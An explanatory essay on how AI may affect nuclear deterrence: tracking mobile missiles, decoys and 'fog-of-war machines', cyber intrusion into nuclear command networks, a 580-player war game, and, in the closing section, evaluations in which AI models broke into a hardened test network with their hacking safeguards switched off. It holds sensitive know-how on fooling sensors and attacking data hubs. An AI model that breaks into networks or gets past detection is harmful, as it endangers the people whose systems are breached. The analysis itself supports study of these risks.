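Cold War satellites passed over a target only now and then. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) expects frequent, unnoticed surveillance through drone video, security cameras, phone tracking, hacked computers and informants. No single source would be enough, so AI would direct the search, combine the clues and send the target's location to a fast missile. Israel tracked Iran's supreme leader in a similar way in 2026, although a leader's compound is easier to watch than a missile truck in a forest.

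Other specialists share this concern. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book, Lin (2025) quotes Rose Gottemoeller, a former US arms control negotiator, who warns that constant sensing and data analysis are making retaliatory forces vulnerable. Lin also quotes the scholar James Johnson, who thinks AI could make hunting mobile nuclear weapons faster, cheaper and more effective, and could let an attacker destroy them without using nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who suggest that the prospect of superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike.

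A tracking system could do harm even if it worked badly. Geist and Lohn (2018) point out in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a paper based on three RAND workshops, that a rival will feel threatened if the system merely seems capable. Russia once planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. Geist and Lohn think that Russia changed this plan because it feared American tracking, and that it may now intend to launch its silo-based missiles while an attack is under way. If so, a false warning would be far more dangerous. Bracken suggests that a similar fear may be behind China's nuclear build-up.

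### Unreliable data and missing possibilities

Geist replies that people have often expected technology to lift the fog of war. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force, General Ronald Fogleman, predicted that early in the 21st century it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. Geist argues that these hopes keep failing because of basic limits on reasoning and computing that better machines will not remove.

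One limit is that the data may be false. As Lin explains the argument, analysts need a theory of which reports to ignore or discount, and they cannot get it from the reports, because a report about reliability may also be false. Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher in a wood, and an intercepted radio message describes it as a dummy. The message could be true, or the launcher's crew could have sent it to protect a real missile. A second message saying the same thing helps only if the analysts have reason to think the two messages did not come from the same deceiver.

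This argument is strongest for evidence that is easy to fake. A false radio message takes almost no effort to send, but a loaded launcher for an intercontinental missile weighs around 100 tonnes, and an inflatable copy will not leave the same ruts in a forest track. The side hiding the launcher can fake the ruts too, with more effort. The amount of protection therefore depends on how many signs the enemy can check and how hard each one is to imitate.

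A tracking program also cannot identify possibilities that nobody thought of. It might classify each vehicle as a launcher, a decoy or a civilian lorry. If the enemy hides a missile in a new kind of vehicle, the program will still choose one of those three categories and may assign a high probability to the wrong one. Bayes' rule cannot correct the mistake, because a hypothesis missing from the program starts with a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

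In *Military Deception: AI's Killer App?* (2019), Geist and his RAND colleague Marjory Blumenthal argued that wrong assumptions would lead even a superintelligent AI to wrong conclusions. They also described a computer-generated picture that looks like a room at first glance but contains no recognisable object. They asked whether an armed force could make a battlefield similarly unintelligible to both people and software by arranging decoys, false signals and real equipment. This was speculation, and they cited no force that had done it.

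A more capable AI could think of more possibilities than a fixed program, and could notice that none of its explanations fits the data well. It might then send a drone for a closer look. The hider therefore cannot rely permanently on the unknown possibilities Geist describes. But the attacker has to discover the new trick before the strike, and may not know that there is one to discover.

### The cost of combining reports

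Even when all the data is true, combining it can take too long. Suppose a satellite photographs ten identical trucks and a drone photographs ten trucks 20 minutes later. Tracking software must match each truck in the drone's picture to one in the satellite's, and there are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways to do this. A third picture raises the number of possible combinations to about 13 trillion. The software can rule out many of these because trucks have a maximum speed, but missed trucks, false detections and decoys add others.

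Computers can match two such lists quickly. Matching three or more is, in general, *NP-hard*, which in practice means that no known method solves every case in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Finding one would settle a major open question in computer science by proving that P equals NP.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, January 2026), applies this idea to sensor data. One of the four competitions is between hiding and finding. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the study describes information fusion as NP-hard and concludes that no amount of processing power guarantees an answer soon enough to be useful. Geist is one of the seven authors, so the study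 develops his argument but does not independently confirm it.

Geist argues that extra data helps rule out wrong pictures of the battlefield but increases the need for computing power faster than anyone can supply it. Lin recounts Geist's analogy of a bureaucracy in which each form may require several others, so an approval may still take centuries even though the clerks work through lunch and overtime. An attacker planning to destroy mobile missiles needs the results before the missiles move.

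Software can ignore data it has no time to process, but it needs a good reason for choosing which reports to discard. If some reports are false, it still has to decide which to believe.

### Fog-of-war machines

*Fog-of-war machine* is Geist's term for an AI-enabled system that confuses enemy sensors and analysts. It would start with accurate data about the hider's own forces, data the enemy lacks. Its operators could measure how a real launcher appears to a radar satellite, simulate the enemy's search, and try thousands of arrangements of launchers, decoys and radio messages. They would use whichever arrangement left the simulated enemy most uncertain, and repeat the calculation as satellites passed and vehicles moved.

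According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team imagines software that directs swarms of decoys, moves real troops when no satellite is overhead and generates fake radio traffic. It would also deliberately show the enemy some real forces, because an enemy who saw only dummies in a certain valley would learn to ignore that valley. Showing a real launcher there once would prevent that.

Geist and Blumenthal suggest making some of the false signals with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes, another tries to detect them, and each improves in response to the other. The enemy would struggle to train its own detector because it would have few confirmed examples of real signals. The hider could make this even harder by adding flaws typical of fakes to its real radio traffic.

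Experts disagreed about such methods at one of the RAND workshops in 2017. A group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target a state's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, thought that states could prevent this because most machine learning is inherently open to manipulation. Later experiments with printed patterns on vehicles, which often worked poorly from the air, suggest that the second group may have been too confident about tricks aimed only at software. A full-size dummy launcher is a safer choice because it can also fool human analysts.

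Very little of this deception requires breaking into a computer. Geist relies mainly on decoys, false signals and altered images. A review of the book in Insight Turkey also lists "real-time information poisoning", which could involve an intrusion, and Geist and Lohn discuss hacking and tampering with training data. But they stress that an attacker can manipulate an AI system's inputs without access to the system. RAND's 2026 study treats cyber attack and defence as a separate competition, and predicts that AI will help defenders by producing software with fewer flaws. If that happens, hiding missiles by corrupting the enemy's databases will become harder, but decoys such as inflatable launchers will still work.

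The argument also assumes that states will respond to a threat. Lin considers it absurd to think that states would do nothing as their nuclear forces became visible. When radar exposed bombers, air forces began flying low, jamming the radars and dropping metal strips called chaff. A state hiding its forces can also test a new trick against its own sensors, whereas the attacker must plan without knowing which tricks it will face.

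But some states may respond too late. Bracken thought in 2020 that Pakistan and North Korea had been slow to see the danger to their small arsenals. Lieber and Press likewise expect the strongest nuclear powers to protect their weapons and weaker ones to struggle to do so. A poor country can afford decoys, but it also needs to know what American or Chinese sensors can see. Insight Turkey criticises Geist for saying little about regions such as South Asia, where this matters most.

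### A search for ten launchers

The book has appendices on the mathematics of tracking and on a Bayesian view of concealment and deception. A simple example with invented numbers shows how the two interact.

Suppose an attacker sees a launcher just before it drives away at 40 kilometres an hour. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and by then the launcher may be up to 20 kilometres away in any direction:

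area = π × 20² = about 1,260 square kilometres

Launchers need roads or firm ground, so the true search area is smaller. It also shrinks quickly as the delay gets shorter, to about 140 square kilometres for a delay of ten minutes. For a ten-minute flight, Geist and Lohn estimate that an attacker would need three of the most powerful American submarine warheads to be confident of destroying one launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close range might be enough, but the victim would probably notice the ships or aircraft carrying them.

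Now suppose the defender has 10 launchers and 90 decoys. The attacker's system flags 90 per cent of the real launchers and a fraction f of the decoys:

share of flagged objects that are real = (10 × 0.9) / (10 × 0.9 + 90 × f)

If 10 per cent of the decoys fool the system, it flags 18 objects, and 9 of them are real. If 60 per cent do, it flags 63, and 9 are real. At three warheads per flagged object, the attacker would need 54 warheads in the first case and 189 in the second. If the decoys were as convincing as real launchers, 1 in 10 flagged objects would be real, which is no better than choosing at random.

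Decoys make the attack expensive, but they do not change the number of launchers that the system misses. If it detects each launcher independently, the chance of flagging all ten is:

0.9¹⁰ = about 35 per cent

To have a 90 per cent chance of flagging all ten, the attacker would have to detect each one about 99 per cent of the time. Bracken's combination of many sensors could achieve this. With a second sensor as good as the first, and independent errors, the results depend on which objects the attacker decides to strike:

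| Objects the attacker strikes | Real launchers struck, on average | Decoys struck if 10% fool each sensor | Decoys struck if 60% fool each sensor | Chance of striking at all ten launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those flagged by one sensor | 9 | 9 | 54 | 35% |
| Those flagged by either of two sensors | 9.9 | 17.1 | 75.6 | 90% |
| Those flagged by both sensors | 8.1 | 0.9 | 32.4 | 12% |

An attacker that wants to destroy every missile has to strike every object that either sensor flags. Against good decoys, destroying ten missiles would mean striking about 86 objects with more than 250 warheads, with a 10 per cent chance of missing at least one missile even if every warhead works. Striking only the objects that both sensors flag uses fewer warheads but will probably miss at least one launcher. Good decoys therefore make a conventional or limited strike very difficult, but a country with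 thousands of warheads might still try to hit everything.

This result depends on the assumption that errors are independent. If the first sensor misses launchers only in heavy cloud, it may find all ten on a clear day and none on a cloudy one. Its chance of finding all ten could then be as high as 90 per cent. This is a strong argument in the attacker's favour, because the attacker can wait for good weather while the defender has to stay hidden the whole time.

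However, the example assumes the attacker knows there are ten launchers. 38 North's *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?* (2025) discusses an estimate that North Korea had deployed no more than ten intercontinental missiles, and notes that photographs and videos suggest it has more than ten launchers. An attacker that had found ten would not know whether there were more. Geist's argument is strongest in such cases, because the defender can hide the number of launchers as well as their positions.

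A surviving launcher does not guarantee retaliation, because its crew must receive an order and the missile must get past any defences. Most leaders would still not risk one nuclear explosion on a city, but a leader who believed that war was already certain might.

### Average cases, approximate answers and a refuted hypothesis

Lin admires the book but raises two points that weaken its argument from computing. Complexity theory describes the worst cases, and the cases a commander meets in practice may be much easier. Delivery companies, for example, plan good routes every day even though finding the best route is NP-hard. If the designers of a tracking system could show that the worst cases would never occur, the system might work well enough.

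An enemy, however, would try to make such cases occur. A fog-of-war machine would look for arrangements of vehicles and signals that the tracking software handles badly, but the enemy would have to create them with real trucks on real roads. The argument from complexity is incomplete because nobody has shown that armed forces can reliably turn an easy tracking problem into an impossible one.

Lin's other point is that approximate answers often take far less computation than perfect ones. Some methods guarantee an answer within a known factor of the best one, if their assumptions about the problem hold. Software that found nine out of ten enemy launchers would be extremely useful in an ordinary battle, but in a nuclear first strike it could leave one missile to destroy a city. An approximate solution can also score almost as well as the best one and still put the launchers in entirely different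 places. Geist and Blumenthal add that a deceiver could exploit flaws in the approximation methods themselves. Lin's point therefore counts more against Geist's general claim about the fog of war than against his claim about nuclear forces.

Part of the theory behind such arguments changed in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had held that 3-SAT, a logic problem that computer scientists use to compare the difficulty of other problems, requires exponential time, meaning that each fixed increase in the problem's size multiplies the work. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI had released an AI-generated refutation with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic posted a separate refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Whether P equals NP remains open.

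Geist's argument does not depend on the hypothesis. If fusion is NP-hard, it follows only that no polynomial-time method can solve every case unless P equals NP. A method can be slower than polynomial but still faster than exponential. Suppose, for illustration, that a better method cut the work for a problem with n parts from 2ⁿ steps to 2^√n. A problem with 100 parts would then take about 1,000 steps instead of about 10³⁰, but one with 10,000 parts would still take about 10³⁰, so large enough problems would remain impractical to solve.

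However, moving the limit could be enough for an attacker if the real problem involved only a few hundred vehicles, because NP-hardness does not determine how long a problem of a particular size will take to solve. The refutation is also a reason not to base a country's security on assumptions about what computers cannot do, since many theoretical results had relied on the hypothesis.

The argument from unreliable data is stronger because it would hold even if someone proved that P equals NP and found a fast, practical way to solve NP-complete problems. The attacker would find the best explanation of its data faster, but that explanation could still be wrong if the hider had planted the data.

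### Doubt for the attacker, confidence for the defender

For deterrence to be stable, an attacker must doubt that it can find every weapon, and the defender must believe that enough will survive. Deception clearly increases the attacker's doubt. Geist expects a "deception-dominant" world in which states protect themselves by impairing their rivals' situational awareness. They would create situations with several reasonable explanations, which, according to Insight Turkey, he calls engineered multistability. The book's conclusion is titled "A Case for (Tempered) Optimism".

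Geist was more pessimistic in 2019. He and Blumenthal expected better deception to help attackers in some circumstances and defenders in others, eventually leaving countries unable to judge the balance between them. They called this "a formula for a more jittery world". Even sincere efforts to build trust might fail, because each side would suspect the other of staging what it showed.

The defender's confidence is harder to secure, because a state cannot easily find out whether its decoys work. An enemy that had seen through them would keep quiet. The CIA knew that its ghost aircraft had fooled Cuban radar crews only because it was listening to their reports, and few states could listen to American targeting staff in the same way. A defender with excellent decoys might therefore still fear that its missiles were exposed, and might build more missiles or plan to launch them early as a precaution.

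Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states with more confidence in their second-strike forces are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways, such as removing people from early warning or putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. States that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or Pakistan, may be more tempted to do so. Russia's interest in a nuclear-armed underwater drone fits this pattern, since Russia is weaker than the United States in conventional forces. If Horowitz is right, hiding missiles successfully would have a second benefit, because a government that felt safe could accept slower warning systems under human control.

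Horowitz acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to know how AI will affect stability. The cautious states he has in mind also differ from the others in wealth and politics, so confidence may not be the cause of their caution.

Horowitz writes that drones could watch mobile launchers continuously and that sensors in narrow seas could detect passing submarines. But Horowitz adds that an attacker would have to track all the launchers at once across a large country and hit them before they moved. Underwater drones have limited power and cannot communicate easily, so watching the oceans would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as in AI. These practical obstacles support Geist's conclusion without relying on complexity theory, although engineers may eventually overcome them.

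Horowitz expects the greatest danger soon after a technology appears, when people trust it too much. A government might then believe an AI system's report that it had found every enemy launcher. Ambiguity-increasing deception would leave the attacker unsure which of 63 possible launchers to strike. Misleading deception might convince it that all ten launchers were parked at one base, and so encourage the attack that the hider wanted to prevent. Geist and Blumenthal emphasise ambiguity-increasing deception, which is the right kind for deterrence.

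Some military leaders think that AI deception makes war more likely. In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, warned that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). Bradley spoke about information in general, while Geist's claim is only about whether an attacker can find nuclear weapons.

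### Whether hiding missiles also corrupts warning

Geist and Lohn recognised in 2018 that the same methods could strengthen or weaken nuclear stability. A state that can fool its rival's tracking software may regain confidence that its missiles would survive, but one that believes it can fool its rival's warning software may be tempted to strike first. They imagine an attacker finding a launch pattern that the other side's AI would classify as harmless while the missiles were on their way.

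Only some of the tools that hide missile launchers could also interfere with missile warning. A dummy launcher in a wood misleads cameras and imaging radars, but it produces no rocket flame for a warning satellite to detect and no incoming track for a warning radar. Fake radio traffic between missile units does not affect warning sensors either. An intrusion into a network that combines data from many sensors is more dangerous, because the same network might also carry missile warnings. Even if the intruders wanted only to hide their own launchers, the victim could not be sure of their intent. Geist's emphasis on decoys and false signals is therefore an advantage of his argument, and a state that wanted stability would avoid hiding its missiles by hacking.

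Decoys could still make false warnings harder to recognise. Officers judge an alarm partly by what they know about the other side's behaviour beforehand, as Petrov did in 1983. If both sides constantly faked the movements of their forces, officers could no longer be confident that apparent calm meant a low chance of attack, so they would find any alarm more convincing. An attacker could also use a fog-of-war machine to conceal its preparations, leaving the victim to depend on a few minutes of sensor data.

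Deploying decoys may also look like preparation for war. Bracken points out that no country has ever sent all its mobile missiles out of their bases, and fears that doing so in a crisis could provoke a rival to strike first. If a state with 10 launchers also sent out 90 convincing decoys, its rival might see 100 launchers heading for their firing positions. More convincing decoys would make this more alarming. A state could reduce the danger by keeping decoys in the field in peacetime, so that its rival would be used to seeing them before a crisis, but the rival would then have years to study them.

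## Cyber access to nuclear command networks

A country that has hidden its missiles well may still be unable to fire them if an enemy has broken into the network that carries launch orders. Decoys do not prevent this, because the intruder does not need to know where the missiles are. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that such an intrusion would be most dangerous if the victim never discovered it.

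The two political scientists are otherwise sceptical about cyberwar and think hacking mostly makes strong states a little stronger, as Lindsay had already argued about Stuxnet. They make an exception for NC3 because hacking depends on secrecy, which conflicts with the openness that nuclear deterrence needs.

### An advantage that a state cannot announce

Nuclear weapons deter only opponents who know about them, and a state can reveal them without losing much military advantage. Knowing about a missile does not make it much easier to stop, and a single missile could destroy a city. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its missile and submarine bases.

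An intrusion usually works only while the victim is unaware of it. Stuxnet took years to develop, and software companies fixed the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A government would therefore have no good way to threaten an opponent with its access to NC3, because a vague threat would sound like a bluff and a detailed one would reveal to the opponent what to repair. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the *cyber commitment problem*.

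In a common theory of war, countries fight because they disagree about who would win. If they agreed, the weaker side could offer terms and both would avoid the damage of fighting. Nuclear weapons usually make agreement easier, since each side can see that a war would be a disaster. Secret access to an adversary's nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) networks undermines this, because only the side with access knows that the other's weapons may not work.

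This argument can be reconciled with Geist's view that uncertainty protects nuclear forces, because a state can show that it has plenty of missiles and still hide where they are. Both arguments also treat an attacker's confidence as the main danger, and a secret intrusion increases that confidence while good decoys reduce it.

### Two countries and an island

Suppose countries A and B both claim an island. While both stand firm, there is some risk that the crisis will end in nuclear war. The island is worth 1 unit to A and 2 units to B, and a nuclear war would cost either of them 100. Standing firm is worthwhile for a country that expects the other to give way if:

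(1 − risk of war) × value of the island > risk of war × cost of war

The highest risk it will accept is therefore:

value of the island / (value of the island + cost of war)

This comes to about 1 per cent for A (1/101) and 2 per cent for B (2/102). Both governments can work this out, so A knows B will hold out longer and gives way early.

Suppose A's hackers secretly get into B's NC3. A believes this gives it an 80 per cent chance of blocking B's retaliation, so it expects to lose 20 instead of 100 in a war. It will therefore accept a risk of about 5 per cent (1/21). B still expects A to give way at 1 per cent, and A expects B to give way at 2 per cent, so both stand firm and the risk climbs to 2 per cent. If they had agreed about A's advantage, B would have given way near the start.

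A could try to avoid the danger by telling B about the intrusion. But B would then repair its network, and A's limit would fall back to 1 per cent.

Real leaders cannot measure the risk of war as precisely as the example assumes. B might decide at 2 per cent that A was bluffing and hold out longer. A's figure of 80 per cent is also a guess, because A cannot fully test its attack on the real network without alerting B. If the true figure were 10 per cent, A would lose 90 in a war and should still give way at about 1 per cent.

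### What the victim notices

Gartzke and Lindsay sort nuclear crises by whether an intruder has really compromised the victim's NC3 and whether the victim detects and repairs the damage:

| | No real compromise | Real compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Victim detects nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| Victim detects a compromise but cannot repair it | The other side can bluff, or the victim fires before it loses its weapons | The other side can demand concessions, or the victim fires before it loses its weapons |
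| Victim detects a compromise and believes it has repaired it | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

Cimbala and Lowther's fear that leaders will strike before an intruder disables their systems belongs in the middle row. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen, but they think it is also plausible that a government which discovers its weakness will make concessions, because it now knows a war would go worse than it had expected. They worry more about undetected intrusions, since a government cannot become more cautious about a weakness it does not know it has.

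The left-hand column includes cases in which a victim detects an intrusion that never happened. The cause may be a faulty alarm, or the adversary may have planted false evidence to make the victim doubt its own weapons. Planting such evidence would be misleading deception, and it would be risky because the victim might fire instead of backing down.

Gartzke and Lindsay think the danger is greatest between a state that is very good at hacking and a much weaker nuclear state, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger state can probably get into the weaker one's command network, and the weaker state may risk war because it relies on a deterrent that no longer works. When they wrote, North Korea had about a dozen bombs and, in their judgement, no meaningful way to deliver them. It now has intercontinental missiles, so a miscalculation could destroy an American city. They expected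 less danger between the United States and Russia, because each defends its networks well.

They also have some evidence that the United States has wanted this kind of access. During the Cold War, an East German intelligence officer obtained documents about an American programme called Canopy Wing. According to the documents, the programme would have blocked Soviet communications immediately before an attack and used computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay admit the details are sketchy. They point out that blocking communications would have been pointless without an immediate strike on the Soviet missiles, because the Soviet Union would have restored its links and expected an attack.

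They describe the risk of nuclear war as minuscule but think that hacking NC3 raises it slightly, which matters because the consequences would be so severe.

### Sensors with two jobs

An intrusion can also be dangerous when the intruder has no interest in nuclear weapons, because nuclear and conventional systems overlap, which is called entanglement. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution quotes the nuclear policy specialist James Acton on this problem in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2026).

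Suppose the United States and China are fighting a conventional war at sea. American infrared satellites detect the missiles that China fires at US ships, so China hacks the ground station that receives the satellites' data. The same satellites would warn of a nuclear attack, so American officers see their nuclear warning failing, as they would expect just before a nuclear strike. If the United States prepared its nuclear weapons for use and the crisis ended in a launch, this would be *inadvertent escalation*, meaning nuclear use that results from conventional operations not intended to provoke it.

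Acton argues that both sides in such a war would have strong incentives to attack shared systems, and that the nuclear networks of one or both could be badly damaged as the war went on. American attacks on Chinese or Russian systems could lead to escalation, but so could Chinese or Russian attacks on American systems, a possibility that he says scholars have hardly considered since the Cold War.

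Spying can cause the same alarm. A government in a crisis wants to know whether its opponent is preparing to launch, and reading the opponent's messages might reassure it. But its hackers must get inside the opponent's network to read them, and they could use much the same access to shut the network down. If the opponent finds their software, it cannot easily tell whether they meant to spy or to sabotage. Satellite photography of a missile base does not create this problem, because a camera cannot disable the base. Malware can also reach systems its creators never meant to attack, as Stuxnet did when it spread far beyond Natanz.

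US forces say they blinded Iran's sensors at the start of Epic Fury, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. If US forces began a war with China in the same way, they might disable sensors that also warn Beijing of nuclear attack, perhaps without knowing it.

Acton's scenario has not happened, and a victim might interpret an intrusion correctly. During a naval war, American officers would expect China to attack the satellites that track its missiles. They would have more reason to fear a nuclear strike if the satellites failed before any fighting began. Lindsay and Joseph Nye have suggested that shared systems encourage restraint, because the attacker may depend on them too or fear the wider consequences of damaging them. Such restraint seems more likely for the internet or civilian satellites than for a military ground station.

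### Hubs, sensors and the shape of a network

Schneider thinks researchers still disagree about whether hacking makes nuclear war more likely partly because they have ignored how states build their networks. She distinguishes inadvertent escalation from deliberate nuclear use, in which leaders choose nuclear weapons to gain an advantage or avoid defeat, and from accidental use, which nobody chooses. A misunderstood order or a failed safety device could cause accidental use.

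She then compares two kinds of network. Some have a few large hubs with few paths between them, so the loss of one hub can disable much of the network. Others, like the internet, have many small nodes and many paths, and can lose a very large number of randomly chosen nodes before they fail. Either kind can be separate from conventional forces or shared with them, which gives four combinations:

| | Few large hubs, few paths | Many small nodes, many paths |
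|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| Separate from conventional forces | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resistant to cyber attack, but least efficient and most expensive |

If a few hubs serve only nuclear forces, an attacker knows what to target and can expect widespread, lasting damage, which may make it confident enough to strike first. If the hubs also serve conventional forces, an enemy has good reason to attack them in a conventional war and may also damage nuclear warning systems. A shared network of many small nodes has no such obvious target, but it may be so complicated that an attack has unexpected effects.

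The safest combination is many small nodes that serve only nuclear forces. States do not build every part of NC3 this way, partly because of the cost and partly because they want very few people to be able to order a nuclear launch. Schneider sees this as a deliberate choice of political control over resilience. Her four predictions come from network theory, and there are no known wartime cyber attacks on nuclear command networks to test them against.

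She applies the scheme to warning sensors. For most of the nuclear age, missile warning relied on a few satellites that seldom had conventional duties. Modern forces have many more sensors, so software can compare their reports and discard one that disagrees with the rest. Falsifying a single sensor therefore achieves little, and each different type requires its own way in. If an attacker had a 1 in 5 chance of breaking into each of five independent sensors, its chance of reaching all five would be:

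(1/5)⁵ = 1 in 3,125

A processing hub receives data from all five sensors. Even with only a 1 in 100 chance of breaking into the hub, an attacker would do much better to try that than to attack the sensors. The sensors might also be less independent than they appear. Schneider warns that standard parts, such as a chip used in many weapons, can create the same weakness throughout a nuclear force.

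An attacker could try to disable a hub by cutting its power or cooling, but hubs usually have backups such as generators, so the effect would probably be short. It could also attack the cables and encrypted radio links that connect the hub to the rest of the network, but this is often a difficult task that requires physical access. In Schneider's view, the most dangerous attack would leave the hub running and insert or alter data. She expects this to become easier as states learn to send malicious code by radio. The software that sorts the data is also easy to mislead, and many operators do not understand how it works. Even small changes to the data might make them distrust everything on their screens, as the Defense Science Board feared in 2013.

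The false alarm of June 1980 supports part of her argument, because the fault was in NORAD's message equipment, not in the sensors. But officers could check the sensor readings separately. A falsified hub is much more dangerous if its users have no other source of data.

Schneider gives less evidence for the step from distrust to nuclear use. She argues that a state worried about its network may put its weapons on alert and let lower-ranking commanders fire them. A frightened crew with false data could then launch without an order from top leaders. But she writes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspect hacking.

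### A war game with 580 players

Much of the evidence for that caution comes from a war game. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, asked 580 people in 115 teams to act as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed country. They ran the game at military colleges, universities and a nuclear weapons laboratory, among other places. About 71 per cent of the players were American and more than half had at least 15 years' professional experience, but only 16 per cent called themselves nuclear experts.

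In the first part of the game, a neighbour of equal strength stirred up an uprising in a border region, took control of the region and threatened to use any means to keep it, including nuclear weapons. In the second part, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. Each team of four to six players chose its response to both crises from a list of 16 actions and explained its plan.

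Schneider and colleagues randomly gave each team one of four sets of information. Some teams learned that they had a cyber attack that could stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, some learned that the neighbour had such an attack against them, some learned both, and some learned neither. In every case the attack had a "high probability of success" but would last for an unknown time.

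No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and 9 per cent did in the second:

| What the team learned | Nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| It can attack the neighbour's NC3, and its own is safe | 41% | 21% |
| It can attack the neighbour's NC3, and its own is vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Its own NC3 is vulnerable, and it has no attack | 28% | 0% |
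| Neither side has an attack | 28% | 0% |

If the four groups were about equal in size, about nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them were among the roughly half of teams that had the cyber attack. If the attack had made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 500 (½⁹). The difference between 21 and 11 per cent is much less reliable, because it amounts to only about three teams.

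The results are evidence against the fear that a vulnerable state will fire first. Among players whose country was vulnerable and had no cyberattack of its own, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

Teams with the cyber attack were much bolder. In the second crisis, 82 per cent used it if their own network was safe and 92 per cent if it was not. More than 30 per cent of the teams without the attack still included one in their plans. Of the 43 teams that planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, 20 relied on the cyber attack alone, 19 combined it with methods such as air strikes, and four left it out. Players tended to take their own attack more seriously than their weakness, although both sets of teams had read nearly identical warnings about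 uncertainty.

Vulnerable teams did take other risks. Some gave lower-ranking commanders permission to launch, or planned to automate retaliation. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour had only hacked its NC3. Schneider later worried that such behaviour could lead to an accident.

The game is a good test of Gartzke and Lindsay's theory as it applies to a confident attacker. It does not test the victim the theory treats as most dangerous, one unaware of its vulnerability, because the vulnerable teams knew they were vulnerable. The teams also had no live opponent, so the game could not show how two governments with different beliefs might push each other towards war. The attack blocked launches and did not falsify warnings, so the game provides little evidence about the corrupted hub that Schneider fears most.

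Schneider and colleagues gave players an unrealistically powerful attack to see whether even that would matter. They also made the two countries equal, which leaves out the pairing that Gartzke and Lindsay consider most dangerous. People in a three-hour game may also be more cautious than frightened leaders, or more reckless because nobody will die.

### Why cyber attacks have rarely led to escalation

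Most research on real cyber attacks is reassuring. Schneider reviews incident databases, studies of hacking during conventional wars, war games and survey experiments, and reports that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises. In some cases they seem to calm a crisis by giving governments a way to respond without killing anyone. Researchers have suggested that physical damage is usually small and temporary, that effective attacks are difficult to prepare, and that people react less emotionally to hacking than to bombs.

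These findings may not apply to NC3. None of the real incidents was a known attack on a nuclear state's command network during a military crisis. A government that discovered such an attack might also keep it secret, so it would be missing from the databases.

The reassuring findings may help explain the danger. Many players in the war game considered hacking less escalatory than other options, mainly because it was covert, so they chose to attack the neighbour's NC3. They may have been right about hacking in general, but this attack would have left the neighbour unable to launch its nuclear weapons, which it might consider far more threatening than an air strike on an ordinary base.

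### How hard it is to get in

These arguments matter less if nobody can get into a nuclear command network. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that the difficulty of gaining remote access and secret control "cannot be overstated". Almost every intrusion requires custom engineering for its target and a great deal of intelligence. Hackers also make mistakes, and a mistake inside NC3 could reveal the operation or have unintended effects.

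Schneider also identifies physical obstacles. Reaching a command centre may require tapping a cable on enemy territory or getting close enough to intercept an encrypted radio link. Satellite links are easier targets because their ground stations stay in one place. Planting a flaw in a weapon's components before delivery would take years of preparation.

Gartzke and Lindsay also cite evidence of weakness in these networks. A US Air Force group described American warning and communications systems as "fragile" in 1979, and the public summary of a 2015 audit still mentioned known gaps. They expect newer nuclear powers to have worse problems. Much of the equipment is old, so it may have unrepaired flaws but also fewer connections for a hacker to use. Outsiders cannot weigh these strengths and weaknesses because governments classify both their networks and their attacks.

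### What AI has changed

AI has made it much easier to break into ordinary networks. In April 2026, an AI model completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder network called Zero Energy, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

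AISI and a security firm spent five months building Zero Energy, a test network that, unlike AISI's earlier ones, had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

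AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than intended. No human defenders were trying to stop them. The lack of defenders matters most for NC3, because the advantage that Gartzke and Lindsay describe depends on secrecy, and an AI that got in but set off alarms would warn the victim.

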